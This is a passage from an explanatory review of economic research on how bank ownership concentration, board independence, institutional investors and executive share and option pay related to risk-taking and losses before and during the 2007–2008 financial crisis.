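The 2002–2004 estimate is useful because the main risk measure covers years before Laeven and Levine observed ownership, so a bank's risk might have affected who owned it. Losses in 1998, for instance, might have led a new investor to buy a large stake by 2001. This is less likely because they found that ownership rarely changed without a merger or takeover. Banks with large owners also had more volatile share prices and, less clearly, more volatile earnings.

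The theory applies best to diversified owners, but the study had no data on the large owners' other assets. Laeven and Levine looked for signs of caution among owners with especially large stakes and found none. The main result also held when they controlled for whether the founder or the founder's descendants sat on the board. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but they are much weaker evidence than data on how much each owner stood to lose.

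### Did large owners cause the extra risk?

The effect roughly halves when Laeven and Levine compare only banks in the same country (country fixed effects), so much of the basic result reflects differences between countries. The largest owners held on average 52% of the cash-flow rights at the Thai banks and 75% at the Indonesian ones. These two countries also had the lowest average z-scores, about 2. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 fell within the study period and could have made the banks look risky regardless of who owned them.

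Laeven and Levine checked that no single country produced their results and that differences in economic volatility did not explain them. But leaving out one country at a time would not remove the effect of a crisis that hit several. The comparison within countries is more convincing for this reason, though less certain statistically. They report that result as significant at the 6% level, but the coefficient and standard error in their working paper imply about 12% on the usual two-sided test, meaning that a link this strong would appear by chance about one time in eight if ownership made no difference.

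They also tried to isolate the effect of ownership with instrumental variables, which predict a bank's ownership and affect its risk only through that ownership. Their main instrument was the average cash-flow rights of the largest owners of the other banks in the same country. One bank's losses can hardly change who owns its competitors, so a tendency for risky banks to attract large owners should not explain a link found this way.

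This method gave an estimate about twice as large as the basic one, which Laeven and Levine took as a sign that the basic comparison understates the effect. But the instrument relies mainly on differences between countries. If weak courts or a financial crisis made all of a country's banks riskier, and were also more common where ownership was concentrated, the estimate would include their effects as well as those of large owners. The larger estimate is therefore weak evidence that large owners cause banks to take more risk.

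Two other instruments were the year the bank was founded and whether its founder still sat on the board. Older banks have had more time to spread their shares among many owners, but the founding year explained only 3% of the differences in cash-flow rights. An old bank may also be safer because it has more experience or better customers. Laeven and Levine wrote that none of their strategies was perfect and called the link between ownership and risk an initial, descriptive finding.

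### When a large owner matters more

They put more weight on how the effect of ownership changed with laws and regulations, because a rival explanation for the basic link would also have to account for these patterns. Deposit insurance provides the clearest test, since it should tempt owners to take risks more than it tempts managers.

The next table applies their estimates to a widely held bank that starts with a z-score of 16 in a country without deposit insurance.

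| | No deposit insurance | Deposit insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Widely held bank | 16 | 13 |
| Largest owner has 50% of cash-flow rights | 22 | 7 |

The widely held bank's drop from 16 to 13 could easily be chance. The drop from 22 to 7 for the bank with a large owner is much larger and fits the theory that insurance increases risk mainly when an owner has the power to exploit it. Without insurance, banks with large owners were, if anything, safer than widely held ones. But only ten of the 47 countries with data had no deposit insurance, so other features of those ten may explain part of the difference.

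Capital rules had opposite effects depending on how concentrated a bank's ownership was. Laeven and Levine used an index of how strictly regulators set, define and verify the capital banks must hold. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index would raise the z-score of a widely held bank from 16 to about 22. If the largest owner had half the cash-flow rights, the score would fall to just under 14. The effect changes sign when the largest owner has about a third of the cash-flow rights.

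This result is consistent with the earlier example, in which owners with more of their own money at stake choose safety. A bank can meet a capital rule by selling shares to new investors, so its most powerful owner does not have to put in more money. If the rule makes the bank less rewarding to own, that owner may look for riskier investments to compensate. Similarly, limits on banks' activities, such as selling insurance, were associated with more risk at banks with large owners and had no clear effect at widely held ones.

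Laws that protect small shareholders weakened the link between large owners and risk. In countries with the strongest protection, a larger stake brought no significant increase in risk. Laeven and Levine attribute this to small shareholders there being able to influence managers through the law, without relying on a large owner. If that were the whole explanation, widely held banks would take more risk where small shareholders have stronger rights, but the study found no clear sign of this. Strong laws may instead stop large owners from running a bank for their own benefit.

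### A larger sample and a weaker link

In *Banks' Ownership Structure, Risk and Performance* (2007), Magalhaes, Gutiérrez and Tribó responded to an earlier version of Laeven and Levine's study. They used data on 818 banks in 40 countries from 2000 to 2005, including many small and unlisted ones. The largest shareholder's stake changed over time at almost 80% of these banks, so they could study changes within banks as well as differences between them. They measured risk mainly by the volatility of a bank's earnings over four years.

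In the whole sample, they found no simple tendency for risk to rise with the largest shareholder's stake. A curve fitted the data somewhat better, with risk rising until the stake reached about 25%, falling until about 78%, and then rising again. At the first peak, earnings volatility was higher by about 0.26% of assets than at a bank with almost no ownership concentration, a sizeable difference given the median of 0.44%. But the statistical evidence for the curve was weak.

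Magalhaes and colleagues suggest that a growing stake at first helps shareholders push cautious managers towards risk. Beyond 25%, close supervision may discourage managers from pursuing new business, or the owner may divert profits at the expense of small shareholders. An owner with almost the whole bank has less reason to divert profits, because most of the money is already theirs. This is a plausible explanation of the shape, but the economists had no direct evidence of diverted profits or discouraged managers.

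Magalhaes and colleagues also repeated the test with the z-score. They found no link in the whole sample, but among the 20 largest banks in each country, a larger stake went with a lower score. The effect was small. An increase of 28 percentage points in the stake lowered the score by about 1.3, compared with the drop from 16 to 10.5 in Laeven and Levine's basic estimate. The effect was no longer statistically detectable once they compared banks with equal leverage.

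They concluded that a low z-score can mislead as a sign of risk, because the score also falls when a bank earns less or has less capital. But lower earnings alone are unlikely to explain Laeven and Levine's basic result. The bank with a z-score of 16 in the earlier illustration earned 1% on its assets and had capital equal to 7% of them. If an owner diverted all its profit, the score would fall only to 14. To reach 10.5, the bank would have to lose 1.75% of its assets in an average year.

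Less capital is a more plausible explanation. The same bank would have a score of 10.5 if its capital were 4.25%, even if its loans were no riskier. But owners can take risk by borrowing more, and adjusting for leverage removes that part of their influence. Demsetz and colleagues had found that large shareholders were associated with thinner capital at American banks with low franchise value, but not with clearly riskier assets. Magalhaes and colleagues' estimate after adjusting for leverage is also too imprecise to show that the link had disappeared.

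Differences in data may explain some of the conflict. Magalhaes and colleagues measured votes instead of cash-flow rights, often knew only an owner's direct shareholdings, and excluded banks whose largest owner was another bank. Laeven and Levine traced ownership more carefully, but they studied only large listed banks and relied more on differences between countries. Together, the studies support a moderate link between owner power and risk-taking at large banks, but they give little reason to expect risk to rise with each increase in an owner's stake.

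### American banks without a large owner

All ten American banks in Laeven and Levine's sample were widely held, so the United States adds no information to the within-country comparison of banks with and without a large owner. The United States also had the sample's highest score for shareholder protection, and at that score a larger stake made no significant difference to risk.

Laeven and Levine inferred that deposit insurance has little effect on bank risk in a country like the United States. Many American banks soon failed or needed rescue. This shows that a banking system can be dangerous without large owners, though it does not refute the estimate, which compares countries over an earlier period. The largest owner's cash-flow rights do not measure the influence that small shareholders have through boards, takeovers and pay, so studies of American banks in the crisis needed other measures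 of shareholder power.

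## Boards and institutional investors in the crash of 2007 and 2008

After the crash, official inquiries blamed weak boards and passive shareholders. Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission set up by the US Congress, said that "a dramatic failure of corporate governance was a central issue of the crisis" (quoted in Beltratti and Stulz, *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*). In a 2009 report for the OECD, *The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis*, Kirkpatrick attributed the crisis "to an important extent" to governance that had failed to guard against excessive risk-taking.

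The British government asked Sir David Walker, a former banker, to review how banks' boards worked. In his report of November 2009, he urged institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, to engage more closely with the banks they owned. He also observed that many of these investors had accepted rising leverage because it increased their returns. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave shareholders of listed companies a non-binding vote on executives' pay at least once every three years. It also made stock exchanges require independent pay committees.

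If weak shareholder power had been the problem, banks whose boards served shareholders well should have fared better in the crisis. The theory of risk-shifting predicts that these banks might instead have taken more risk. Economists could test both predictions because large banks differed widely in their boards and owners.

Before the crash, the boards of American banks were about as independent as those of nonfinancial companies. *Governance and the Financial Crisis* (Adams, 2009) compared listed American banks with nonfinancial companies between 1996 and 2007. The 93 banks in its 2007 sample held 69% of the assets of all American commercial banks. On average, bank boards had more independent directors than those of nonfinancial companies. Among companies of similar size, the share of independent directors was 1.2 percentage points lower at banks, a small gap given that the average for nonfinancial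 companies was 65%. The United States had also tightened its rules on boards after Enron collapsed in 2001, and the New York Stock Exchange required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. These comparisons don't show whether bank directors understood mortgage securities or challenged the executives who bought them.

### Large banks around the world

*The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) studied how shareholders of large banks fared from July 2007 to December 2008. It covered 164 banks in 32 countries, each with more than $50 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Todesco reports in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* that the average bank's shares lost 52% of their value, with individual results ranging from a loss of 99.5% to a gain of 29%.

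The economists scored each bank's board with data from Institutional Shareholder Services, a company that advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. The score combined features such as the board's size, transparency, committee make-up and the independence of its directors. A higher score meant that the board was friendlier to shareholders by the usual standards. An earlier version with 98 banks, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009), included similar scores for auditing, pay policy and takeover defences.

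Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had significantly worse returns in the crisis and cut their lending more. The economists found no significant effect from any other aspect of governance they measured, including whether a shareholder controlled more than 10% of the bank. In the 2009 version of their paper, they judged a bank's balance sheet more important than either governance or regulation. Banks did better if they had more capital and relied more on deposits, which are less likely than short-term market funding to be withdrawn in a panic.

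The banks that investors had favored in 2006 lost the most. Todesco gives average returns for the quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis and the quarter that did best.

| | Return in 2006 | Return from July 2007 to December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter of banks | +38.7% | −85.2% |
| Best quarter of banks | +26.0% | −15.2% |

If we ignore the first half of 2007, $100 invested in the worst group at the start of 2006 would have grown to about $139 and then shrunk to about $20. In the best group, it would have grown to $126 and then fallen to about $107. Shareholders in the worst group would therefore have made about $13 more in 2006, but later lost about $119.

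Beltratti and Stulz, in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, offer two interpretations of the result for boards. Either the conventional view of good governance is wrong, or banks with more shareholder-friendly boards took risks that the market rewarded until the crisis brought unexpectedly large losses. They think the second interpretation is supported by the fact that banks with high returns in 2006 tended to do worse in the crisis. This pattern shows that shareholders had rewarded the strategies that later failed, but not that boards had chosen those strategies to please them. The board effect also remained when they controlled for 2006 returns, so it can't be due only to shareholder-friendly boards being more common at banks that the market had favored.

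The 2009 version points out that banks could hardly have chosen their 2006 boards because they foresaw the crisis. The crisis losses are therefore unlikely to have influenced the boards, but a third factor could have influenced both. For example, a bank expanding into securities trading might have recruited more outside directors to reassure investors.

The sample also left out some of the most fragile lenders, because it included only companies with loans of at least 10% of assets and deposits of at least 20% of assets. The economist Gary Gorton noted in his discussion of the study that this excluded Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that relied heavily on market funding and suffered a run in September 2007. The results are for large deposit-taking banks and may not apply to lenders like Northern Rock.

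The result for boards only partly challenges the official diagnosis. The OECD also criticized risk management, which a score based on a board's independence and size barely measures. A bank could score very well and still lack a strong risk officer. But the result does undermine the idea that the usual shareholder-friendly reforms would have protected banks.

### Were banks with friendlier boards riskier beforehand?

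The 2012 paper states only that banks with friendlier boards "were not less risky before the crisis". In slides from the same year, *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, Stulz goes further and reports that these banks had a lower distance to default in 2006, meaning they were riskier. This is consistent with the paper's wording.

Beltratti and Stulz's earlier slides show that this measure is the z-score, not the one based on share prices. A lower score still means a riskier bank, but the z-score was a poor guide to which banks would suffer in this crisis. Stulz reports that the banks that did better in the crisis had lower scores in 2006 than the banks that did worst. Their share prices had moved more for reasons specific to each bank, and had been just as sensitive to the stock market and to property prices. The only clear sign that they were safer was their ratio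 of tangible equity, which was 50% higher.

We have some evidence that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards took more risk, but it comes from a measure that failed to identify the banks in most danger, so the published paper's cautious wording is safer to rely on. Stulz nevertheless thinks the result counts against the policy response. He sees no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk, and asks why the Dodd-Frank Act included governance measures at all.

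Other results in the study show only a loose connection between banks' measured risk before the crisis and their returns during it. Banks in countries with formal deposit insurance had more volatile shares before the crisis, as the theory would predict, but did not do worse during it. Banks in countries that restricted their activities did better in the crisis, although they had not been less risky beforehand. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that the restrictions happened to keep these banks out of businesses that did unexpectedly badly.

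### Institutional investors and risk before the crisis

In *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) tested separately whether banks had taken more risk before the crisis and how their shareholders fared in it. They studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries, each with assets of more than $10 billion. Of these, 177 were banks and most of the rest were insurers. They measured share returns from January 2007 to September 2008, ending just before the biggest government rescues. The average firm's shares lost 29%.

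They measured board independence as the percentage of directors who were not full-time employees of the firm, a generous definition that counts the firm's retired executives as independent. They also measured institutional ownership, the fraction of shares held by professional investors, and checked whether any shareholder had more than 10% of the votes.

Erkens and colleagues measured risk before the crisis using the credit-rating company Moody's December 2006 estimates of each firm's chance of defaulting within a year. Moody's bases these estimates on accounts, share prices and records of past defaults. Erkens and colleagues compared firms in the same country and industry, allowing for size and leverage. The following table converts their results into the effect of a 10-percentage-point difference, such as 60% institutional ownership instead of 50%.

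| 10 percentage points more | Return in the crisis | Chance of default, as estimated in December 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional ownership | 3 points lower | 14% higher |
| Board independence | 4 points lower | 5% higher, but could easily be chance |

Firms with more institutional ownership also had more volatile share prices between 2004 and 2006, so both measures indicate more risk before the crisis.

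The median estimated chance of default was only about 0.04%, or 4 in 10,000. In less than two years, 28 of the 296 firms had left the stock market, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, though some of the others had not failed. The estimates were far too optimistic as forecasts. They are useful here only for ranking firms, and their ranking of firms by institutional ownership agrees with what happened to the firms' shares.

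Institutional investors may have encouraged managers to take more risk, as Erkens and colleagues suggest, or they may simply have preferred riskier firms. A fund manager seeking high returns in a rising market might have favored banks with aggressive strategies. Erkens and colleagues argue that the crisis was an outside shock, so firms had not chosen their governance in response to it. This reduces the concern about reverse causation for returns during the crisis, but not for the link between institutional ownership and earlier risk-taking.

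Large shareholders made no clear difference to firms' returns during the crisis. Firms with large shareholders had slightly more volatile share prices beforehand, and their estimated probability of default was about a third higher, though that difference could be due to chance. This fits the moderate link between large owners and risk that Laeven and Levine had found.

The pattern was different in the Asian crisis of 1997–98. Erkens and colleagues cite studies in which firms did better when outsiders monitored them more closely, because managers at other firms took more of the company's money for themselves as business worsened. Outside investors can prevent such abuse, but the larger danger at big Western financial firms in 2007 and 2008 was losses on investments that shareholders had liked.

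### Why independent boards did worse

Firms with more independent boards lost more in the crisis, but Erkens and colleagues found no clear sign that these firms had taken more risk. They propose that independent directors instead pushed managers to raise new capital once losses appeared. This made firms safer but was expensive for existing shareholders.

Suppose a bank owes uninsured lenders 92, and its assets will be worth either 100 or 88 with equal odds. It sells new shares for 5 and keeps the money in cash. The new investors will pay 5 only for shares that are worth 5.

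| Average value of | Without new capital | With 5 of new capital |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders' claim | 90 | 92 |
| New investors' shares | – | 5 |
| Existing owners' shares | 4 | 2 |

Without new capital, the bank fails half the time, and its lenders lose 4 when it does. With it, assets in the bad outcome are worth 93, so the lenders are repaid in full. This raises the value of the lenders' claim by 2 at the expense of the existing owners, whose shares lose half their value. A board that looked after only those owners would not sell the new shares, even though the sale prevents a failure and involves no gamble.

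During the crisis, 57 of the 296 firms sold new shares, raising an average of 2% of their assets. Firms with more independent boards raised more. Around each announcement, the firm's shares fell by an average of 2.3% relative to the world market, and the annual cost of insuring its debt against default fell by 0.04 percentage points relative to the market. If the announcements had only revealed that the firms were in worse trouble than investors thought, insurance should have become more expensive. The fall in its cost suggests that value moved from shareholders to lenders, as in the example.

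Erkens and colleagues repeated the test of returns without these 57 firms. Boards that were 10 points more independent now went with returns about 1 point lower, instead of 4, and the link could easily be chance. The result for institutional ownership did not change. The new capital probably also helped firms survive. Firms that raised it were less likely to disappear from the stock market than other firms whose shares had fallen by a similar amount, although the evidence for this is fairly weak. Shares in the firms that raised capital did no better afterwards.

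Capital raising plausibly explains some of the poor returns of firms with independent boards, but it may not explain all of them. Even if 10 extra points of independence had made every firm sell new shares, the average drop of 2.3% at the announcement would not account for a gap of 4 points. Investors may have expected some of the sales, so part of the drop may have come before the announcement. The firms that needed capital were also likely to be those with the largest losses, so leaving them out removes some of the firms whose earlier risks had turned out worst.

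The evidence that independent boards did not take more risk is also weaker than it looks, because the estimate is imprecise. A 10-point difference in board independence could have changed the chance of default by anything from −14% to +28%, a range that includes the effect found for institutional ownership. Erkens and colleagues can rule out a very strong link between independent boards and risk, but not a moderate one.

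Their explanation may also apply to Beltratti and Stulz's result, because the board score in that study included independence. Some of the banks with more shareholder-friendly boards may have done badly because their directors raised capital, not because they had taken more risk earlier. Banks in countries with powerful supervisors also had worse returns, and Beltratti and Stulz suggested in 2009 that this might be because the supervisors made them raise capital. Poor crisis returns are therefore not enough to show that shareholder-friendly boards had encouraged risk. The result for institutional ownership is stronger because it does not depend on firms that raised capital and is consistent with the measures of earlier risk.

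### Which banks received bailouts?

Bailouts seem a better test than share returns because they put public money at risk. In October 2008, the US government began buying shares in banks under the Capital Purchase Program, part of its main rescue scheme. In the 2012 version of *Governance and the Financial Crisis*, Adams reports that banks that took rescue money had boards that were more independent than those of other banks. Adams concludes that recent governance reforms might deserve some of the blame placed on boards.

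But directors who wanted to raise capital from private investors might also have wanted it from the government, especially as the government's terms were cheap. Adams's result could reflect the same caution that Erkens and colleagues describe. Without evidence on what these banks did before the crisis, we can't conclude that independent directors made them riskier.

In *Management insulation and bank failures*, Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues (2021) examined a more direct form of shareholder power, the ability to replace the board. They used the charters, bylaws and state laws governing 276 American banks to work out how long a majority of shareholders would need to take control of each board. Many banks have a staggered board, on which only a third of the directors face election each year, so shareholders would normally need two annual meetings to win a majority of seats. But if shareholders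 can call a special meeting and dismiss directors without giving a reason, they can take over almost at once.

About three-quarters of the banks had staggered boards, but only 37–38% had managers who were safe from removal until a second annual meeting. Ferreira and colleagues called these managers insulated. Activist investors were less likely to buy large stakes in their banks, which supports the idea that the rules protected the managers.

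The program gave money to 56% of the banks. Banks whose managers were insulated in 2003 were 18 to 22 percentage points less likely to receive it in most comparisons, including those between banks of similar size and leverage. A staggered board by itself made no difference. Banks whose managers became more insulated between 2003 and 2006 were also less likely to receive money, but this result rests on few cases because the rules rarely changed.

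A bailout is an imperfect sign of weakness because some banks were too weak to qualify. Ferreira and colleagues identified 14 such banks and another eight that later failed without receiving money. When they counted both groups as troubled, the gap between insulated banks and the rest grew to 33–35 points. This is good evidence against the possibility that insulated banks got fewer bailouts because their managers had run them too badly to qualify.

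Some of the other banks had been approved for the money but refused it, and banks with insulated managers were 28 percentage points more likely to do so. Ferreira and colleagues infer that these banks were stronger and did not need the help. But the program also limited executives' pay, so insulated managers may have found it easier to refuse cheap capital that their shareholders would have welcomed. Ferreira and colleagues doubt this explanation because insulated managers were not clearly less likely to apply. However, Congress tightened the pay limits in February 2009, after many banks had applied, so some managers may have changed their minds. Part of the gap in bailouts could therefore reflect managers' concern for their own pay.

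*Shareholder Empowerment and Bank Bailouts* (2012), an earlier version of the study, also looked for differences in the banks' business. Between 2003 and 2006, banks with insulated managers were less likely to increase the share of their income from activities other than lending, such as trading. In 2008, they held a smaller proportion of complex, hard-to-sell securities. Both findings fit the theory that managers protected from shareholders run safer banks. But in the 2021 version, banks with more of this other income were, if anything, slightly less likely to receive a bailout, so a shift away from lending is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

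Ferreira and colleagues stress that their index predicts bailouts but may not show what caused them. Cautious banks might have adopted protective rules for other reasons, although the gap did not shrink as the researchers controlled for more differences between banks. Among studies of American banks in this crisis, theirs comes closest to measuring small shareholders' power over managers.

Insulation from shareholders had no clear link to a bank's profits, market value or share returns. If insulated banks were safer, their shareholders should have lost less in 2007 and 2008. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the bailouts may have hidden the difference, because public money kept weak banks in business and supported their share prices. Taxpayers would then have borne some of the riskier banks' losses, which would not appear in the share returns.

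## Executive pay and the crisis, studies from 2009 on

Shareholders can influence a bank through executive pay, even if they never vote out a director. Many politicians and economists blamed executive pay for the crash, usually because they thought it had encouraged executives to act against shareholders' interests. The theory of risk-shifting suggests the opposite problem, that pay in shares and options may have aligned executives' interests too closely with those of shareholders.

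### How shares, options and bonuses reward risk

In the earlier example of a bank with $100 billion in assets, the safe choice leaves the shares worth $10 billion in total, while the risky choice gives them an equal chance of being worth $23 billion or nothing. The table shows what the chief executive would have, in millions of dollars, under three kinds of pay.

| | Safe choice | Coin toss, good outcome | Coin toss, bad outcome | Coin toss, on average |
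|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the shares | 100 | 230 | 0 | 115 |
| Option to buy 1% of the shares for $100 million | 0 | 130 | 0 | 65 |
| Bonus of $10 million if profit reaches $2 billion | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Her shares are worth more on average if the bank gambles, but she may still refuse if they are most of her wealth. With only the option, she has nothing to lose by gambling, because she doesn't have to use it if the shares fall. The bonus favors safety, since the safe choice already earns it. But if the target were a profit of $5 billion, she could reach it only by taking the coin toss. A bonus also cannot fall below zero, so she gets the same bonus after a bad year as after a ruinous one.

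Researchers usually measure an executive's equity incentives and option incentives. Equity incentives, often called delta, are the change in her wealth when the share price moves by 1%. An executive with $50 million of shares and no options has equity incentives of $500,000. Option incentives, or vega, are the change in her wealth when the yearly volatility of the share price rises by one percentage point. In *Executive Compensation and Business Policy Choices at U.S. Commercial Banks*, DeYoung, Peng and Yan (2010) calculated both measures for large American banks between 1994 and 2006. The median chief executive gained about $361,000 from a 1% rise in the share price and $63,000 from a one-point rise in volatility.

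Option incentives should encourage risk-taking. The effect of equity incentives is harder to predict, because a large shareholding lets an executive profit from shifting losses to others but also puts her own wealth at risk.

### The chief executives with the most at stake

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) covers 95 American banks, including investment banks, with complete data on their chief executives' pay and holdings at the end of 2006. The median chief executive had shares and options worth $35.6 million, more than eight times a year's pay. For every $1,000 that shareholders gained, the median chief executive gained $10. The equivalent figure for the larger half of S&P 500 companies in 1996 was $4.36.

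Banks whose chief executives had stronger equity incentives did worse in the crisis. A one-standard-deviation increase in those incentives was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008, and with a return on equity 10.5 points lower between mid-2007 and September 2008. If the crisis had come from executives neglecting their shareholders, these banks should have done better.

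Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured equity incentives in logarithms, so an increase of one standard deviation means that the chief executive gains about 4.7 times as much from the same percentage rise in the share price. Doubling the incentives was associated with share returns about 4.3 percentage points lower. The result did not depend on investment banks such as Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, whose chief executives had the largest holdings.

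Other kinds of pay showed no robust link to poor performance. The chief executive's percentage stake in the bank had no clear link to share returns, but larger stakes were associated with lower profits when the economists excluded investment banks. Option incentives made no clear difference. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary had lower returns in a simple comparison, but the link disappeared when the economists controlled for market value and the ratio of book value to market value.

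The weaker result for percentage ownership suggests that bank size could account for part of the link, because an executive's equity incentives in dollars depend on both her share of the bank and the bank's size. In a separate test of return on equity, however, the link remained after the economists controlled for market value, earlier volatility and capital. Their result for options is also inconclusive, because they counted only volatility's effect on the value of options. As they note, volatility may also raise the value of ordinary shares in a highly leveraged bank.

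Fahlenbrach and Stulz think chief executives with more at stake took risks that looked profitable for shareholders but turned out badly. In a 2009 summary also titled *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, Stulz called it implausible to blame the crisis on a conflict between chief executives and shareholders. Pay could still have contributed to the harm to others, because an executive whose interests match the shareholders' also has an interest in gambling with insured deposits. Poor returns during the crisis do not by themselves show that this happened.

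### Did the executives see the losses coming?

Fahlenbrach and Stulz reasoned that executives who knew they were taking bad risks would have sold their shares before the crash. But more than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no sales in 2007 or 2008. In most quarters, chief executives as a group sold about 2% of their holdings, and new grants roughly replaced what they sold.

The average chief executive therefore lost $31.5 million by the end of 2008 on shares that had been worth $61.5 million at the end of 2006. The median loss was $5.1 million. Their options also lost most of their value. At the end of 2006, 12% of the options that banks had granted before 2007 had an exercise price above the share price, but two years later about 70% did. Executives can make deals that protect them against a fall in the share price without selling their shares. The law required them to disclose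 such deals, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reports of any.

These losses are good evidence that most chief executives did not expect a crash in 2007 or 2008. They are weaker evidence about what the executives knew when they chose their strategies. Luo and Song (2012) point out in *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis* that someone can know a large loss is possible without foreseeing a crisis. The owners in the coin-toss example know the odds exactly and still lose everything half the time, so heavy losses are compatible with deliberate risk-shifting.

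### Cashing out at Bear Stearns and Lehman

The heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman seemed the clearest examples of executives who had ruined themselves along with their banks. Bear Stearns' chairman, who had been its chief executive until January 2008, held shares worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007 and sold them for $61 million in March 2008. Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million from the peak.

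Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, replied that these figures leave out what the executives had already taken home. They added up the bonuses and share sales of each bank's top five executives from 2000 to 2008 and compared the total with the value of the executives' holdings at the start. The amounts are in millions of 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
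| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of remaining holdings | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Holdings at the start | 798 | 601 |
| Gain | 664 | 413 |

The executive teams at Lehman and Bear Stearns both made large net gains, while shareholders who held on from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. Neither bank made its executives return bonuses they had earned on profits that later vanished. The executives had also sold shares steadily. The Lehman executives whose 2008 holdings are known sold 23.5 million shares between 2000 and 2007 and still held 18.8 million in 2008. Their counterparts at Bear Stearns sold 8.1 million and held 6.8 million.

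Executives who can sell their shares while still in the job have a reason for short-termism, or raising current profits or the current share price even though this lowers the company's long-run value. Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, illustrate this with a strategy that has six equally likely outcomes each year. In five of them the bank earns $500 million, and in the sixth it loses $5 billion. The strategy loses about $417 million a year on average. But if investors believe the worst possible loss is only $1 billion, they will expect an average gain of $250 million and bid up the shares. The strategy has a 58% chance of producing at least three good years in a row, which would give the chief executive time to sell many of her shares at the higher price.

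Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives did not foresee the collapse and would have made much more if their banks had survived. They add that the executives may have been too optimistic for their incentives to matter. The executives' gains include rewards for up to nine years of work, so they do not show that the executives earned more by gambling than they would have by running safer banks. The study does refute the argument that executives who lost so much at the end could not have had a reason to take excessive risks.

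### The same test at 14 institutions

Bhagat and Bolton extended the test to the chief executives of 14 large institutions. These included the first nine recipients of money from the government's rescue scheme, as well as Bear Stearns, Lehman, the mortgage lender Countrywide and the insurer AIG. The economists compared the cash the chief executives took out with what they lost on their shares in 2008. The result depends on the starting year, as the next table (in millions of dollars) shows.

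| | Net share sales | Salary and bonus | Loss in 2008 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | 1,771 | 891 | 2,013 | +649 |
| 2002–2008 | 1,398 | 667 | 2,013 | +52 |
| 2004–2008 | 1,132 | 469 | 2,013 | −412 |

For the longest period, the difference was positive at 10 of the 14 institutions. Bhagat and Bolton conclude that the executives knew they were taking bad risks, because executives who hadn't foreseen the losses would have lost money along with their shareholders. But an executive who didn't foresee the losses could also have earned and sold more over nine years than she lost in 2008, because the figures include ordinary salaries and it is sensible to sell some shares to diversify.

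Whether an executive came out ahead can depend on the comparison. Lehman's chief executive took out $485 million and lost $796 million in 2008, so Bhagat and Bolton put him $311 million behind. Bebchuk and colleagues instead subtract the value of his holdings at the start of 2000 from what he took out, which puts him about $222 million ahead. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs, which survived, were also behind on Bhagat and Bolton's measure, so the size of these gains and losses doesn't reliably show who had gambled.

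Comparing the 14 institutions with other banks is more informative. Between 2000 and 2008, the median chief executive at the 14 sold shares, net of purchases, worth 60% of what he had held in 2000. The figure was 18% at 49 lenders that later received rescue money, and 4% at 37 that received none. Shareholders of these 37 lenders also earned better returns. This fits the idea that executives who kept their shares ran their banks more carefully. But the 14 institutions were far larger, and if they paid more in shares, their executives also had more new shares to sell.

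In their draft, Bhagat and Bolton wrote that pay incentives "led to" excessive risk-taking. In the published version, *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (2014), they wrote only that the two "are correlated", which is all this comparison can support.

The dispute matters for shareholder power because short-termism and risk-shifting harm different people. Stronger long-term owners might have prevented short-termism, which hurts shareholders who hold on, but stronger owners would make risk-shifting worse, because it benefits shareholders at the expense of insurers and taxpayers. The poor returns that Fahlenbrach and Stulz found at banks with strong equity incentives don't show which was more important, because an executive with many shares she is free to sell may be tempted by both.

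### Options and risk before the crisis

Studies of banks' earlier behavior provide more direct evidence on risk. Chen, Steiner and Whyte (2006), in *Does stock option-based executive compensation induce risk-taking?*, examined American commercial banks between 1992 and 2000. Banks used more option pay after deregulation gave them more freedom. Banks that relied more on option pay had more volatile share prices, which moved more with the market and also varied more in response to events specific to each bank.

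DeYoung and colleagues studied how such banks used their money, using 881 yearly observations on 134 banks from 1994 to 2006. Banks whose chief executives had stronger option incentives earned more of their income from activities other than traditional lending. They also held more mortgage securities without government backing, many of which contained subprime or other risky loans. They kept fewer property loans on their own books, so they would have looked safer by a simple count of those loans. These links grew stronger after 1999, when a new law let banks expand further into investment banking and insurance.

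Boards may also adjust pay to suit a strategy the bank has already chosen. To separate the two effects, DeYoung and colleagues estimated three equations together, one each for the bank's strategy, option incentives and equity incentives. Each equation included a variable that the others left out, such as local economic conditions in the equation for strategy. The method works only if these variables have no direct effect on the outcomes in the other equations. Some alternative versions of the model failed the statistical tests for this, although the main results stayed the same. The study provides good evidence that options encouraged risk, but weaker evidence than an experiment would.

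The economists also found that boards reduced risk-taking incentives at banks that were already risky. But DeYoung told the University of Kansas, in *Professor examines risk-taking incentives of bank CEOs prior to financial crisis* (2012), that boards of the largest banks had not done this. In the version they published in 2013, DeYoung, Peng and Yan also found that chief executives responded most to the incentives at larger banks.

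Similarly, Kogut and Harnal found that at 117 financial firms from 1995 to 2008, pay in shares and options increased the estimated probability of default, while cash bonuses reduced it. We would expect this if executives could earn most of their bonus without taking large risks and would lose it if their firm failed.

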